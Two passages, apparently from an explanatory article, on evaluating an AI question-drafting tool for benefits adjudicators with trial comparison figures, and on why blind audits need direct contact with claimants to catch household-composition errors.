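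A comparison with past work would also have been misleading. Reviewers preferred the AI's unedited questions to the ones the department had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and the original ones in 31%. But adjudicators working without AI during the trial did at least as well, beating the original questions by 56% to 26%. The tool may still have helped some people, since the two adjudicators who said it often suggested new topics wrote better questions with it.

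Even a blind audit can repeat an error if the auditor uses the same file. An auditor who reads the woman's form will also see a household of three and reach the same refusal. For at least part of the sample, the auditor has to contact the claimant and ask who lives there, who buys the food and whose income pays for it.
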